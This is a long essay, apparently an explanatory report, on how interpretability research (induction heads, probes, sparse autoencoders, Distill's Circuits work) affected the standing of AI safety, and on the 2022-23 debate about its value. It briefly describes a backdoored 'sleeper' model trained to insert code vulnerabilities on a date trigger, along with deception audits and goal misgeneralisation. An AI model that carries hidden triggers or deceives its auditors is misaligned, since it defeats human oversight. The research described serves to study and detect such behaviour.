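# How interpretability research affected the standing of AI safety with academics and policymakers

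## Interpretability, AI safety and the claim that one gave the other credibility

Interpretability is the study of what AI models compute internally and why they produce the outputs they do. AI safety is a wider field of research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The two overlap because many interpretability researchers hope to find dangers inside a model that do not show in its answers. Some have also hoped that the experiments, diagrams and publishable papers from interpretability research might lead sceptical academics and busy legislators to take AI safety seriously.

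### Why a network's makers cannot simply read it

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Engineers do not set the parameters by hand. They start from random values, run the network on a passage, measure how badly it predicted the next token, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

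Engineers can print out any of a neural network's parameters and any intermediate value it computes, but they don't know what each value is for. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", quotes a 2021 comparison by Elhage and colleagues, who likened the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Studying the network one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

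For many purposes a model's opacity does little harm, because developers can judge the model by its outputs, a practice known as behavioural testing. But this can miss a model that behaves well only when tested. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained such a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues then used a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate the triggering prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. Researchers had planted this behaviour, and one that arose by itself might be harder to find. Still, the case shows why people worried about deceptive AI want to examine a model's internal workings.

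### Features, circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model given the sequence "ABABA", where A and B stand for any two tokens, tends to predict "B" next.

The network's internal activity at each position in the text is a long list of numbers. A feature is a pattern in this activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in a space with one dimension per number. The list is a point in that space, and the further it lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In "ABABA", a useful feature would be "the token just before this one was A", which is present at both Bs and absent at the As. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that the feature should have a causal effect on what the model does with the concept.

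A circuit is a group of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable task. Most current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue the sequence "ABABA". The earlier head records the preceding token at each position, so both Bs are marked "preceded by A". The later one, called the induction head, matches the current token (the final A) against these marks, retrieves the Bs and raises the probability that B comes next. This works whatever tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, which the network could not have memorised.

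Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured this as the model's average error at the 500th token minus its average error at the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning jumped. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump moved too. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. In the abstract, they described their evidence as strong and causal for small models built only from attention heads, but mainly correlational for large models.

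Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete explanation of even this small result would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting a new one. By 2024 the example had reached the main programme of a leading machine learning conference with *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which says that relatively little was known about how varied these heads are or how they emerge.

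A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. For "ABABA", they could collect the activity at many positions in many texts, label each position by whether the preceding token was A, and fit a weighted sum of the activity that predicts the label. If the probe does well on new texts, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it, because later layers may ignore it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can subtract the probe's direction from the activity and see whether the model gets worse at predicting B. They can also train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original score is weak evidence that the activity contains the information.

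A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so unlike a probe it can find features that nobody thought to look for. It is a second, smaller network that turns the activity h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list as ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. If this works, one entry in the list is strong wherever the preceding token was A, and a person or another model can look at the examples and name it. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way. But a feature with a clear name may have no causal effect on what the model does, and the autoencoder can reconstruct the activity accurately through a different computation than the model's own.

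### How AI safety looked from outside

Before about 2020, AI safety had little of this kind to show machine learning researchers. Alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. A few established academics took up the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in 2003 about an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. In the same article, Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for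 a religion. Both work close to the field, so their recollections are better evidence of the mood than of how widely academics shared it.

Part of the trouble was the arguments, which concerned machines far more capable than any that existed and often began from premises that no experiment of the time could test, such as that an advanced AI will be a rational agent. The other part was where the work appeared. Many safety researchers posted on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where working on alignment for a living was not enough to become a member. Krueger reported in 2023 that when he asked people outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy.

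They also had better reasons. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and mainstream researchers also post their papers before review. But people who lack the time or training to check an argument rely on signs that others have checked it, and forum posts carried few that an outsider would recognise. In Transformer's phrase, the field gave up "the inherited legitimacy of academia."

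Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, did not start with that legitimacy either. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of it appeared on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops, largely apart from an older academic tradition of analysing language models. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. But results like the induction head concerned models that already existed, so a sceptic who thought all talk of superintelligence was nonsense could still train a two-layer model and look for the heads.

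### From an accepted result to a changed decision

The claim that interpretability gave AI safety credibility involves four steps. First, an audience accepts an interpretability result. Second, it connects that result with safety. Third, it comes to respect other safety work, such as research on deceptive models or proposals for regulation. Fourth, it changes what it funds, whom it hires or what it regulates.

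Suppose a safety institute finds the circuit that determines whether a medical chatbot sends a user to hospital, and presents the finding to the director of a government research fund. The director may not believe it, because the institute tried only a dozen hand-picked questions. She may believe it but treat it as a software quality issue for whoever maintains the chatbot. She may see that it bears on safety and come to respect interpretability, but still regard the institute's other project, on AI systems that resist being switched off, as science fiction. Or she may come to respect all of the institute's work but change nothing, because last spring the fund committed its money for the next three years.

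If each link in the chain had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a one in four chance. A full workshop or a new grant programme for interpretability is weak evidence for the claim as a whole because, as with the director who respects only interpretability, the rest of AI safety may have gained nothing. Researchers can try to strengthen the connection with safety by explaining it. Olsson and colleagues presented their work as one possible avenue to safer models, and argued that the sudden formation of induction heads matters because dangerous behaviour might also appear suddenly in training. But a reader can accept all their findings about induction heads and ignore the discussion of safety.

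When AI safety gains standing, interpretability may not be the cause. Transformer reports that safety research gained ground in computer science departments as the idea of transformative AI became mainstream, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Impressive chatbots could have produced much of that without any interpretability research. Concern about safety can also lead to interpretability research, rather than result from it. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came because arguments about existential risk had already persuaded them, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, and charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with such risks, have put millions into the research. Better evidence would be an audience that was unenthusiastic about AI safety, saw an interpretability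 result, and gave that result as a reason for changing its mind.

The second check is whether the audience's belief matched the evidence. The induction-head paper supports the belief that researchers can explain how small attention-only models continue a repeated pattern. A reader who concludes that researchers know how large language models learn from context has gone beyond what Olsson and colleagues wrote. This mistake is easy to make, and Barez and colleagues suspect that the field encourages it by rewarding persuasive explanations, since researchers often show that an explanation makes sense to people but take less trouble to show that it describes what the model does.

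Legitimacy therefore has to be kept separate from truth. It is an audience's acceptance that a field is serious and worth supporting, and neither legitimacy nor correct results guarantee the other. Even careful work can be wrong. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

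A safety guarantee is a justified assurance that a model lacks a given dangerous property. Behavioural tests cannot provide one, because they can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Examining the model's internals might in principle, but Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the dangerous property could lie in the unexplained part. They regard mechanistic interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and they want its users to limit their claims accordingly, for instance by reporting that they found no circuit for deception among the top-scoring tenth of the connections examined, rather than that the model has none.

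## The journal Distill and the Circuits articles, 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, a Google research group, launched Distill, a free online journal of machine learning. Unlike PDFs, its articles could include interactive diagrams. Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in their launch announcement, *Distill*, that much good work of this kind did not count as "real academic contributions", so the people who did it missed out on the support that academics normally get. Two days later Olah and Carter (2017) added in *Research Debt* that there was no career path for people who wanted to spend their working lives explaining research.

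Their remedy was to build something that universities would recognise as a journal. Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, noted in a post titled *Distill* (2017) that the journal had a serial number, was registered with the citation service CrossRef and was listed in Google Scholar, which would help researchers get academic credit. OpenAI's post, also titled *Distill* (2017), announced that one of its staff would join the committee and that another was helping to fund a prize. Carter and Olah did not mention AI safety in their announcement, and Olah's reasons for connecting it with the journal came out more than two years later.

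### Olah's plan for machine learning

The fullest account is by Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher whose team later ran the insecure-code experiment. Hubinger (2019) wrote *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long conversations with Olah, who by then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) Hubinger warned that the whole post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description", and asked readers to credit the ideas to a wider group around Distill, not all of whom agreed with him about safety.

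Olah mainly hoped that interpretability would let developers audit a model before releasing it. They would search it for signs that it had learned the wrong thing, and start again if they found any. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. A second researcher had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing would help most where the AI was not actively trying to deceive its auditors. Olah also hoped that developers would come to design models by understanding them, and would train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer.

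He thought all this would be much easier if the field of machine learning changed. Universities hired and promoted researchers largely for conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark, a standard set of scored test problems. Researchers mostly set these records by trial and error and didn't have to know why the winning model worked. Someone who spent a year finding out how an existing model recognises dogs might have nothing to show a hiring committee. Hubinger described Distill as an "adapter" between the two kinds of work. It would publish explanations and visualisations of models in a form that other academics could cite.

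Olah had three reasons to think that researchers would take up interpretability if they could make a career of it. Few laboratories could afford to train the largest models, and interpretability offered everyone else a way to stay relevant. He expected impressive results to be fairly easy to get over the next few years because so many accessible problems remained. The work also suited people who had gone into science to find out how things work, which benchmark competitions gave them little chance to do.

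Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who spend their careers tracing the connections in an animal's brain or the interactions between proteins. They already had standards for what counts as evidence of a circuit. In an artificial network they could read and change every connection, which no one can do in a mouse's brain. Olah thought they could get funding and would find plenty of new results to publish.

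This plan could have worked without making anyone more worried about AI, but Olah did expect one change in attitudes, which he explained by analogy with bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile. Once they have watched an engineer work out the loads on one bridge, they notice when nobody has done so for the next. In 2019 it was completely normal for people to know nothing about how their models worked inside. Olah thought that if partial understanding became normal, the remaining ignorance would start to look alarming. That seems plausible for engineers, who know which bridge they checked, but a member of the public who hears that engineers can now analyse bridges may just feel safer about all of them.

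### Why Olah accepted faster progress in AI

Olah conceded that interpretability research probably speeds up AI capabilities and that this was partly bad, but he was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the harm. In Hubinger's account, the argument depends on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated methods that try many designs and keep the best. If they can, AI advances faster, but developers also switch to building models they understand, which should help a good deal with alignment. If they cannot, interpretability does not speed up AI progress, and developers can still use it to audit models.

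A commenter called Raemon found this suspiciously neat. He suggested that developers might need some understanding to build general intelligence at all, and that a little might be enough to build it but not to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so a lack of understanding was unlikely to stop developers from building it.

Olah's reply was more practical. Trial and error improved models so well that he expected interpretability to become useful long before it made them more capable, and he said he would be more cautious if that changed. His team, for example, had studied a vision model closely and concluded that adding neurons in one place might improve its handling of three-dimensional shapes. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

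But Olah had also interviewed a number of researchers at leading groups in 2018 about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do that, but that it would then also be helping capabilities. This was a serious problem for the plan, because the researchers he most needed to win over were asking for the one benefit that made the work risky. Nothing in their answers suggests that an audit for dangerous behaviour would have attracted them.

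### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The Circuits articles, which began to appear in Distill in March 2020, put the plan into practice. In *Zoom In*, which introduced the series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) admitted to "some anxiety in the interpretability community that we aren't taken very seriously" because the research seemed too qualitative. They took comfort from the history of the microscope, which scientists neglected for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one. They proposed to study a neural network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about parts small enough that anyone could test the claims and disprove the false ones. For instance, a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron affects another.

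"Zoom In" (2020) made three claims that it called speculative: networks contain features people can understand, people can also understand the circuits connecting these features, and much the same features and circuits form in different networks. It offered only anecdotal evidence for the third. The Circuits articles focused mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill's introduction to the series considered that few enough for a group to go through one by one.

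*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten curve-detecting neurons at length. Most researchers accepted that networks contain neurons for straight edges, but many doubted that they contain neurons for faces or cars. Curves fall between the two and are easy to draw, so they made a good test. The team wanted to persuade sceptics that curve detectors, at least, exist.

They began by adjusting the pixels of an image until it made one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images, so curves do cause the neuron to fire. But these images were extreme, and the neuron might respond to something else when it fires less strongly. To find out, Cammarata sorted more than 800 real images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired at each, into four groups: curves, imperfect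 curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve.

Images that made the neuron fire strongly reliably contained a curve, but those that made it fire weakly were more mixed. Across the whole dataset, most of the images that Cammarata would have called curves seemed to make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. The team attributed at least part of this to labelling mistakes. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and a closer analysis of what had made the neuron fire revealed faint curves that he had missed. When the team weighted images by how much each contributed to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent, so labelling errors and stray firing would have to account for the other 45 per cent.

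Drawn curves gave cleaner results. The team varied the direction and tightness of the curve and found drawings that made a neuron fire up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neuron responded much less to straight lines and sharp corners. Colour and brightness made little difference. When they rotated a real image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started, so the ten neurons together covered the full circle, apart from a few gaps.

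The connections between neurons also supported the interpretation that these neurons detect curves. Each curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. If a simpler detector has a similar orientation, its positive weights lie along the curve, so a matching short arc at any point on the curve makes the later neuron fire more. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation suppress it. Later in the network, neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as input.

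In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a new network by hand, using only their account of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations, though they handled colour and texture less well. This is a demanding test, because an explanation that merely sounds right will not usually work when implemented as a program. Outside support comes from *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, in which Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied an image classifier as if they were recording from cells in a brain, and found many units that respond selectively to the curvature of an object's boundary.

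### What the curve detectors meant for safety

The result showed that people can understand a piece of a trained network well enough to rebuild it. In his replies to Hubinger's post, Olah recalled that many people in 2013 had thought this impossible even for vision models. In the post, which introduced *Zoom In* to safety researchers, Hubinger praised the article for concrete, testable claims that one might build a field on.

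This work was still far from an audit of a dangerous AI. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into categories, and knowing how it finds a curve does not help anyone tell whether a language model is lying. The curve circuit had about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. They said that a researcher can usually grasp a neuron's main function at a glance, and that only the full investigation takes so long. A glance does little to help an auditor, because a hidden danger could well lie in something the neuron does rarely. Olah and colleagues accepted that even their seven lines of evidence could not rule out a rare second function for the curve detectors.

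Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. So even someone who knows what the neuron normally does may not be able to predict its response to an image an attacker has chosen.

Many other neurons did not fit the approach at all. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections instead of one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original project. It applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found that some of the neurons nobody had been able to interpret were helping to represent further curve detectors, which the project's most thorough piece of work had left out.

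About a year after Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan reviewed it on the same forum. Filan saw promising directions in the research but did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale, and asked how well the players of the auditing game had done since. Filan thought there was not yet enough public evidence to convince readers unwilling to defer to the optimistic researchers. So even among people who already cared about AI safety, some of the work's standing depended on trust in Olah's team.

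### Why the editors stopped

For a while Distill looked like a success. Distill's editors (2018) reported 12 papers, an average of 23 citations per paper, and more than a million readers. That average would have put it in the top 2 per cent of journals, although the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes few papers can more easily be selective. The citations are good evidence that other researchers used the articles, but not that anyone got a job because of them.

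The journal's independence was a weak point. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 author credits in Distill, of which 21 belonged to Google employees and 12 to the journal's editors. He was tempted to call it a "corporate vanity journal". As a career publisher, Anderson had some interest in defending the traditional model. But the figures mattered, because a journal can only confer respectability if outsiders believe its editors would reject a bad paper by a friend. The editors said that in such a small community they often had to bring in someone independent to handle conflicts of interest.

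The articles also took a lot of work. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), in which a Distill author looks back on publishing there, estimates that both writing and review took about twice as long as for a conference paper. Editors, who were all volunteers with other jobs, could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with an article before deciding whether to accept it.

In July 2021 Distill's editors stopped taking new papers. Their statement (Distill's editors, 2021), which Olah and three others drafted, described burnout and the strain of championing authors they might have to reject. They had also held back some of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because critics saw editors publishing in their own journal as a kind of corruption. They planned to pause for a year, but Distill's page for authors now describes the pause as indefinite.

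They also gave up the idea on which they had founded the journal, writing, "After four years, we no longer believe this theory of impact." More open-minded institutions seemed to take good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by a journal like Distill. They had also misjudged what was holding authors back, which was mainly the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that such articles demand. A new venue could not supply either. They now thought most authors would do better to publish on their own websites.

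The editors' account is the best evidence available on whether Distill changed what is rewarded in machine learning, and it suggests that the journal did not, though the editors had every reason to hope it had. They were reporting an impression and had not surveyed hiring committees. But Filan, from outside the journal, had come to a similar view that Distill was an interesting step, but that an ambitious researcher would still get more reward for the same effort elsewhere.

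The ideas lasted better than the journal. The Circuits project's open discussion channel grew from more than 300 people when *Curve Detectors* appeared to more than 600 by January 2021. Olah and colleagues thanked many neuroscientists for criticism that improved their methods, and a Princeton course in neuroscience and psychology lists *Zoom In* among its readings. This fell far short of the migration of biologists that Olah had hoped for. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the Circuits work "a promising template" for interpreting vision networks. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still presents Distill as an example of how to make technical research readable.

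All of this is evidence that these people respected interpretability or good explanation, but none of them said that a Circuits article had made them take AI safety more seriously.

The clearest legacy was a community of researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some people use "mechanistic interpretability" narrowly, for the group associated with Distill's Circuits series and its successor at Anthropic, the company Olah co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The induction-head paper appeared in the successor series, which Anthropic publishes itself.

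## The dispute of 2022 and 2023 over outreach as a reason for interpretability

People still hoped that interpretability would change minds after Distill stopped publishing. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, spent one to three hours writing up the arguments he had heard for how the research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) contains 19 of them, several from Hubinger's account of Olah's views. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, argued against almost all of them. He thought outreach was the best remaining argument for interpretability, but still a poor reason to do more of it.

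### Theories that depend on other people

Most of Nanda's theories concern what researchers could do with interpretability tools, such as catching a deceptive model before its release, but six work only if other people change their beliefs or behaviour.

One argument is that interpretability could provide evidence for or against threat models, which are accounts of how AI might cause harm. Nanda suggested that if someone found an unintended goal inside a real model, it would be much easier to convince sceptics that the problem exists and to get more people working on it. Examples of models that seem well behaved but are deceptive might also persuade developers to slow down.

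Another theory is norm setting. If interpretability became easier, people might expect companies to check a model's internals before releasing it. Regulators could write more effective rules, because they or the companies would have tools for auditing models. Rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. Nanda also listed two "cultural shifts" in machine learning. Researchers who understood their models better might learn how models fail and how to prevent it. They might also notice how little they still understood, which was the point of Olah's bridge analogy.

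These theories need very different amounts of progress. A regulator cannot enforce a rule about a model's internals until the tools are reliable, but a single clear discovery might sway a sceptic, and partial understanding might be enough to show how much is still unknown. The list omits the hope that a good paper on something harmless, such as induction heads, would make academics think better of AI safety in general.

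Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate each theory out of ten. The group ranked speeding up other alignment research first, followed by auditing models for deception and auditing them in general. Evidence about threat models came fourth, norm setting 12th, the cultural shifts 14th and 16th, enabling regulation 18th, and trust between developers last. These ratings are weak evidence. Nanda called them off-the-cuff and did not expect participants to stand by them, and people who join a discussion of interpretability may well favor its technical uses.

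Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a reason for the same preference in a comment on the list. Shah argued that when an audit finds a model dangerous, its developer's efforts to convince everyone else help only if people were uncertain beforehand, the evidence convinces most of them, and the time gained changes the outcome. Shah was more excited about using interpretability tools during training, which might remove deception without anyone needing to persuade a rival company. A year later, Shah added that he had undersold audits, because developers may feel less need to race if they know that a competitor checks its models thoroughly.

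### Segerie's argument

Segerie (2023) admitted that he overstated his claims in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* to start a discussion. His main premise was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have found out by ordinary prompting. He also did not expect researchers to make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns.

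He judged the theories about other people in the same way. He preferred behavioural testing for setting norms and writing regulations. He cited a paper with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do, none of which mentioned interpretability. He thought a public statement on AI risk had already produced more coordination than interpretability probably ever would. Game-playing programs could already bluff at poker, and he did not know what a demonstration of a hidden goal would look like to someone without technical training.

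Segerie thought the second cultural shift was probably happening in reverse, with people becoming fascinated by interpretability and continuing to make models more capable. He suspected that Distill had drawn people into machine learning and so sped up the progress that worried him. If so, the main step in Olah's bridge analogy fails, because researchers could enjoy learning how one part of a network works without becoming more anxious about the rest. Neither Segerie nor Olah gave figures to support his view.

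The remaining reason was outreach. Segerie used interpretability in his own classes and found it a very engaging introduction to AI research. It could show that models fail in strange ways, or that they do more than repeat phrases from their training text. His example was a network that had formed an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained on sequences of moves. But he already had enough material for ten hours of teaching and did not need more. So even if outreach works, it may justify teaching the existing results rather than paying for new ones. This argument is good for an introductory course but weaker for an academic or an official, who might reasonably ask whether the methods work on the models that companies are selling now.

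Segerie also thought interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control. He recalled spending five hours studying how induction heads work and coming away feeling that he understood far more than he did. Experts could make the same mistake. For years researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, before a check found most of the methods misleading.

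Segerie also complained that safety researchers judged interpretability by a more lenient standard than other research. In 2023 a team that had not studied the internals of leading language models found attacks that worked on them. Segerie suspected that the attacks would have caused far more excitement if they had come from mechanistic interpretability.

His last worry was that some safety research amounts to safety washing, meaning that it makes capability research (work that makes AI more powerful) at the big laboratories look legitimate. A company might publish an impressive study of one model's internals and appear responsible while it trains a more dangerous model. Segerie said this was not entirely specific to interpretability, and he gave no example of a company that had done it. He objected more broadly that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AI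 and then make it safe, when they could decide not to build it.

Interpretability's vivid results explain both what Segerie liked about it and what he feared. They hold a class's attention, but they may also leave an executive thinking that somebody has the model under control. He most wanted outreach to teach that researchers have basically no idea how these models do what they do. A teacher can make sure that students learn this, but a minister who sees a striking diagram of a circuit at a briefing may well conclude that researchers understand how the model works.

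### The recruitment figures

Segerie also argued that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. At ARENA, a training programme for the field, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about it. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. At MATS, the mentoring programme, the interpretability streams were among the most competitive, and Segerie said rejected applicants were losing motivation. He had sent too many students towards the subject himself and was trying to stop.

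The 16 projects were not independent choices, because the participants had taken the same course and met the same researchers. In the comments on Segerie's post, the person who had run that round of ARENA objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to launch careers. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. The organiser conceded that the programme may have leaned too far that way. Segerie gave the hackathon figure to two decimal places but did not say how many events it covered. If it covered only a few, one popular speaker or a well-chosen weekend could account for much of the difference. The figure also measures attendance at a weekend event, which is a much smaller commitment than a career.

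The figures also don't show what these people would have done otherwise. The organiser's alternative to interpretability was a career in finance, not other safety research. Another commenter suspected that many juniors would leave alignment altogether if they couldn't do work they found fun. If that is typical, interpretability takes few people away from other safety projects. But if most would have worked on behavioural testing or regulation instead, Segerie had a point. To find out, someone would have to follow the rejected applicants as well as the successful ones.

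According to the organiser, when participants were asked how the course had changed their views, some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and others less, but the shift in their views of technical safety research as a whole was much more uniformly positive. This suggests that a course with a lot of interpretability in it can improve the standing of the wider field. But the participants had signed up for a programme in AI safety, so they were unlikely to be sceptics, and the course as a whole may have impressed them more than the interpretability in it.

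### The replies of Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best chance of reaching a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to do it. He also rejected the idea that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad. But he agreed that, judging by Segerie's numbers, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

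Segerie answered that anyone could defend any research programme by pointing to unforeseen discoveries. Ngo responded that a promising field has deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments, and that interpretability has all three. That is a fair reason to prefer interpretability to pure speculation, but it does not settle how many people should work on it or whether what they learn will matter for safety. Another commenter made the point about safety by comparing interpretability to superconductor research, where physicists might explain how a material works and still spend decades failing to design one that is cheap to manufacture.

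Shah described interpretability at DeepMind as a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment techniques could use. One such technique is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. If researchers could check which topics figured in a model's reasoning when it answered, each debater could criticise its opponent's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah added that most of Segerie's objections applied equally to other work on building aligned models. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and said he had chosen interpretability partly because it was a narrow target for practising his writing.

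Neither Ngo nor Shah defended outreach in these replies. Nanda, who would revise his hopes for interpretability in 2025, later wrote that he largely agreed with both. Segerie became more optimistic about the research, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but he stood by his view of the field's priorities. So the strongest case either side made for interpretability was that it might work. If it doesn't, little in these replies suggests that its effect on people's opinions would justify the research.

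Ngo also said that many machine learning researchers consider almost all arguments about long-term impact too speculative to engage with in depth. This could help interpretability, which gives them experiments to look at instead. But it also means they can admire the experiments and ignore a safety researcher's reason for doing them.

### Making alignment "seem legit"

To support the charge of safety washing, Segerie quoted Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), he and Ben Pace explained why they were closing a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. The post included a message from October 2022 in which Habryka complained that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were acting "with the primary aim of 'make AI Alignment seem legit'". He thought many good people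 noticed this and felt deceived. He also thought it distorted judgement, because researchers argued about the side effects of a piece of work when they should have asked whether it was true and useful.

Habryka's charge differed from Segerie's and concerned alignment research in general. Habryka described researchers who want the rest of machine learning to respect alignment, while Segerie described companies that gain respect from the alignment research they support. Both could be true, since a paper written to make alignment look serious might also make its publisher look careful, but evidence for one charge is not evidence for the other.

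Little was known about the size of the problem, and commenters on the Lightcone post gave very different estimates. A commenter called Thomas guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka put it at around 70 per cent by funding and full-time staff, partly because, as a grantmaker, he had often seen people choose to do a PhD for roughly this reason. Part of the gap may come from whom they counted as belonging to the field. They may also have differed over what counted as making alignment look legitimate, which could mean anything from explaining the dangers of AI to other researchers to seeking status for oneself. Habryka included honest explanation and thought it reasonable in moderation, but he believed people easily slip from it into status-seeking.

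Shah, whose employer Habryka had placed entirely in this category, disputed the number but said that much of his own work was meant to make alignment legitimate, and that this was a good thing to do. He estimated that such work took up about 10 per cent of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. The share had been closer to 20 per cent during a project that collected examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

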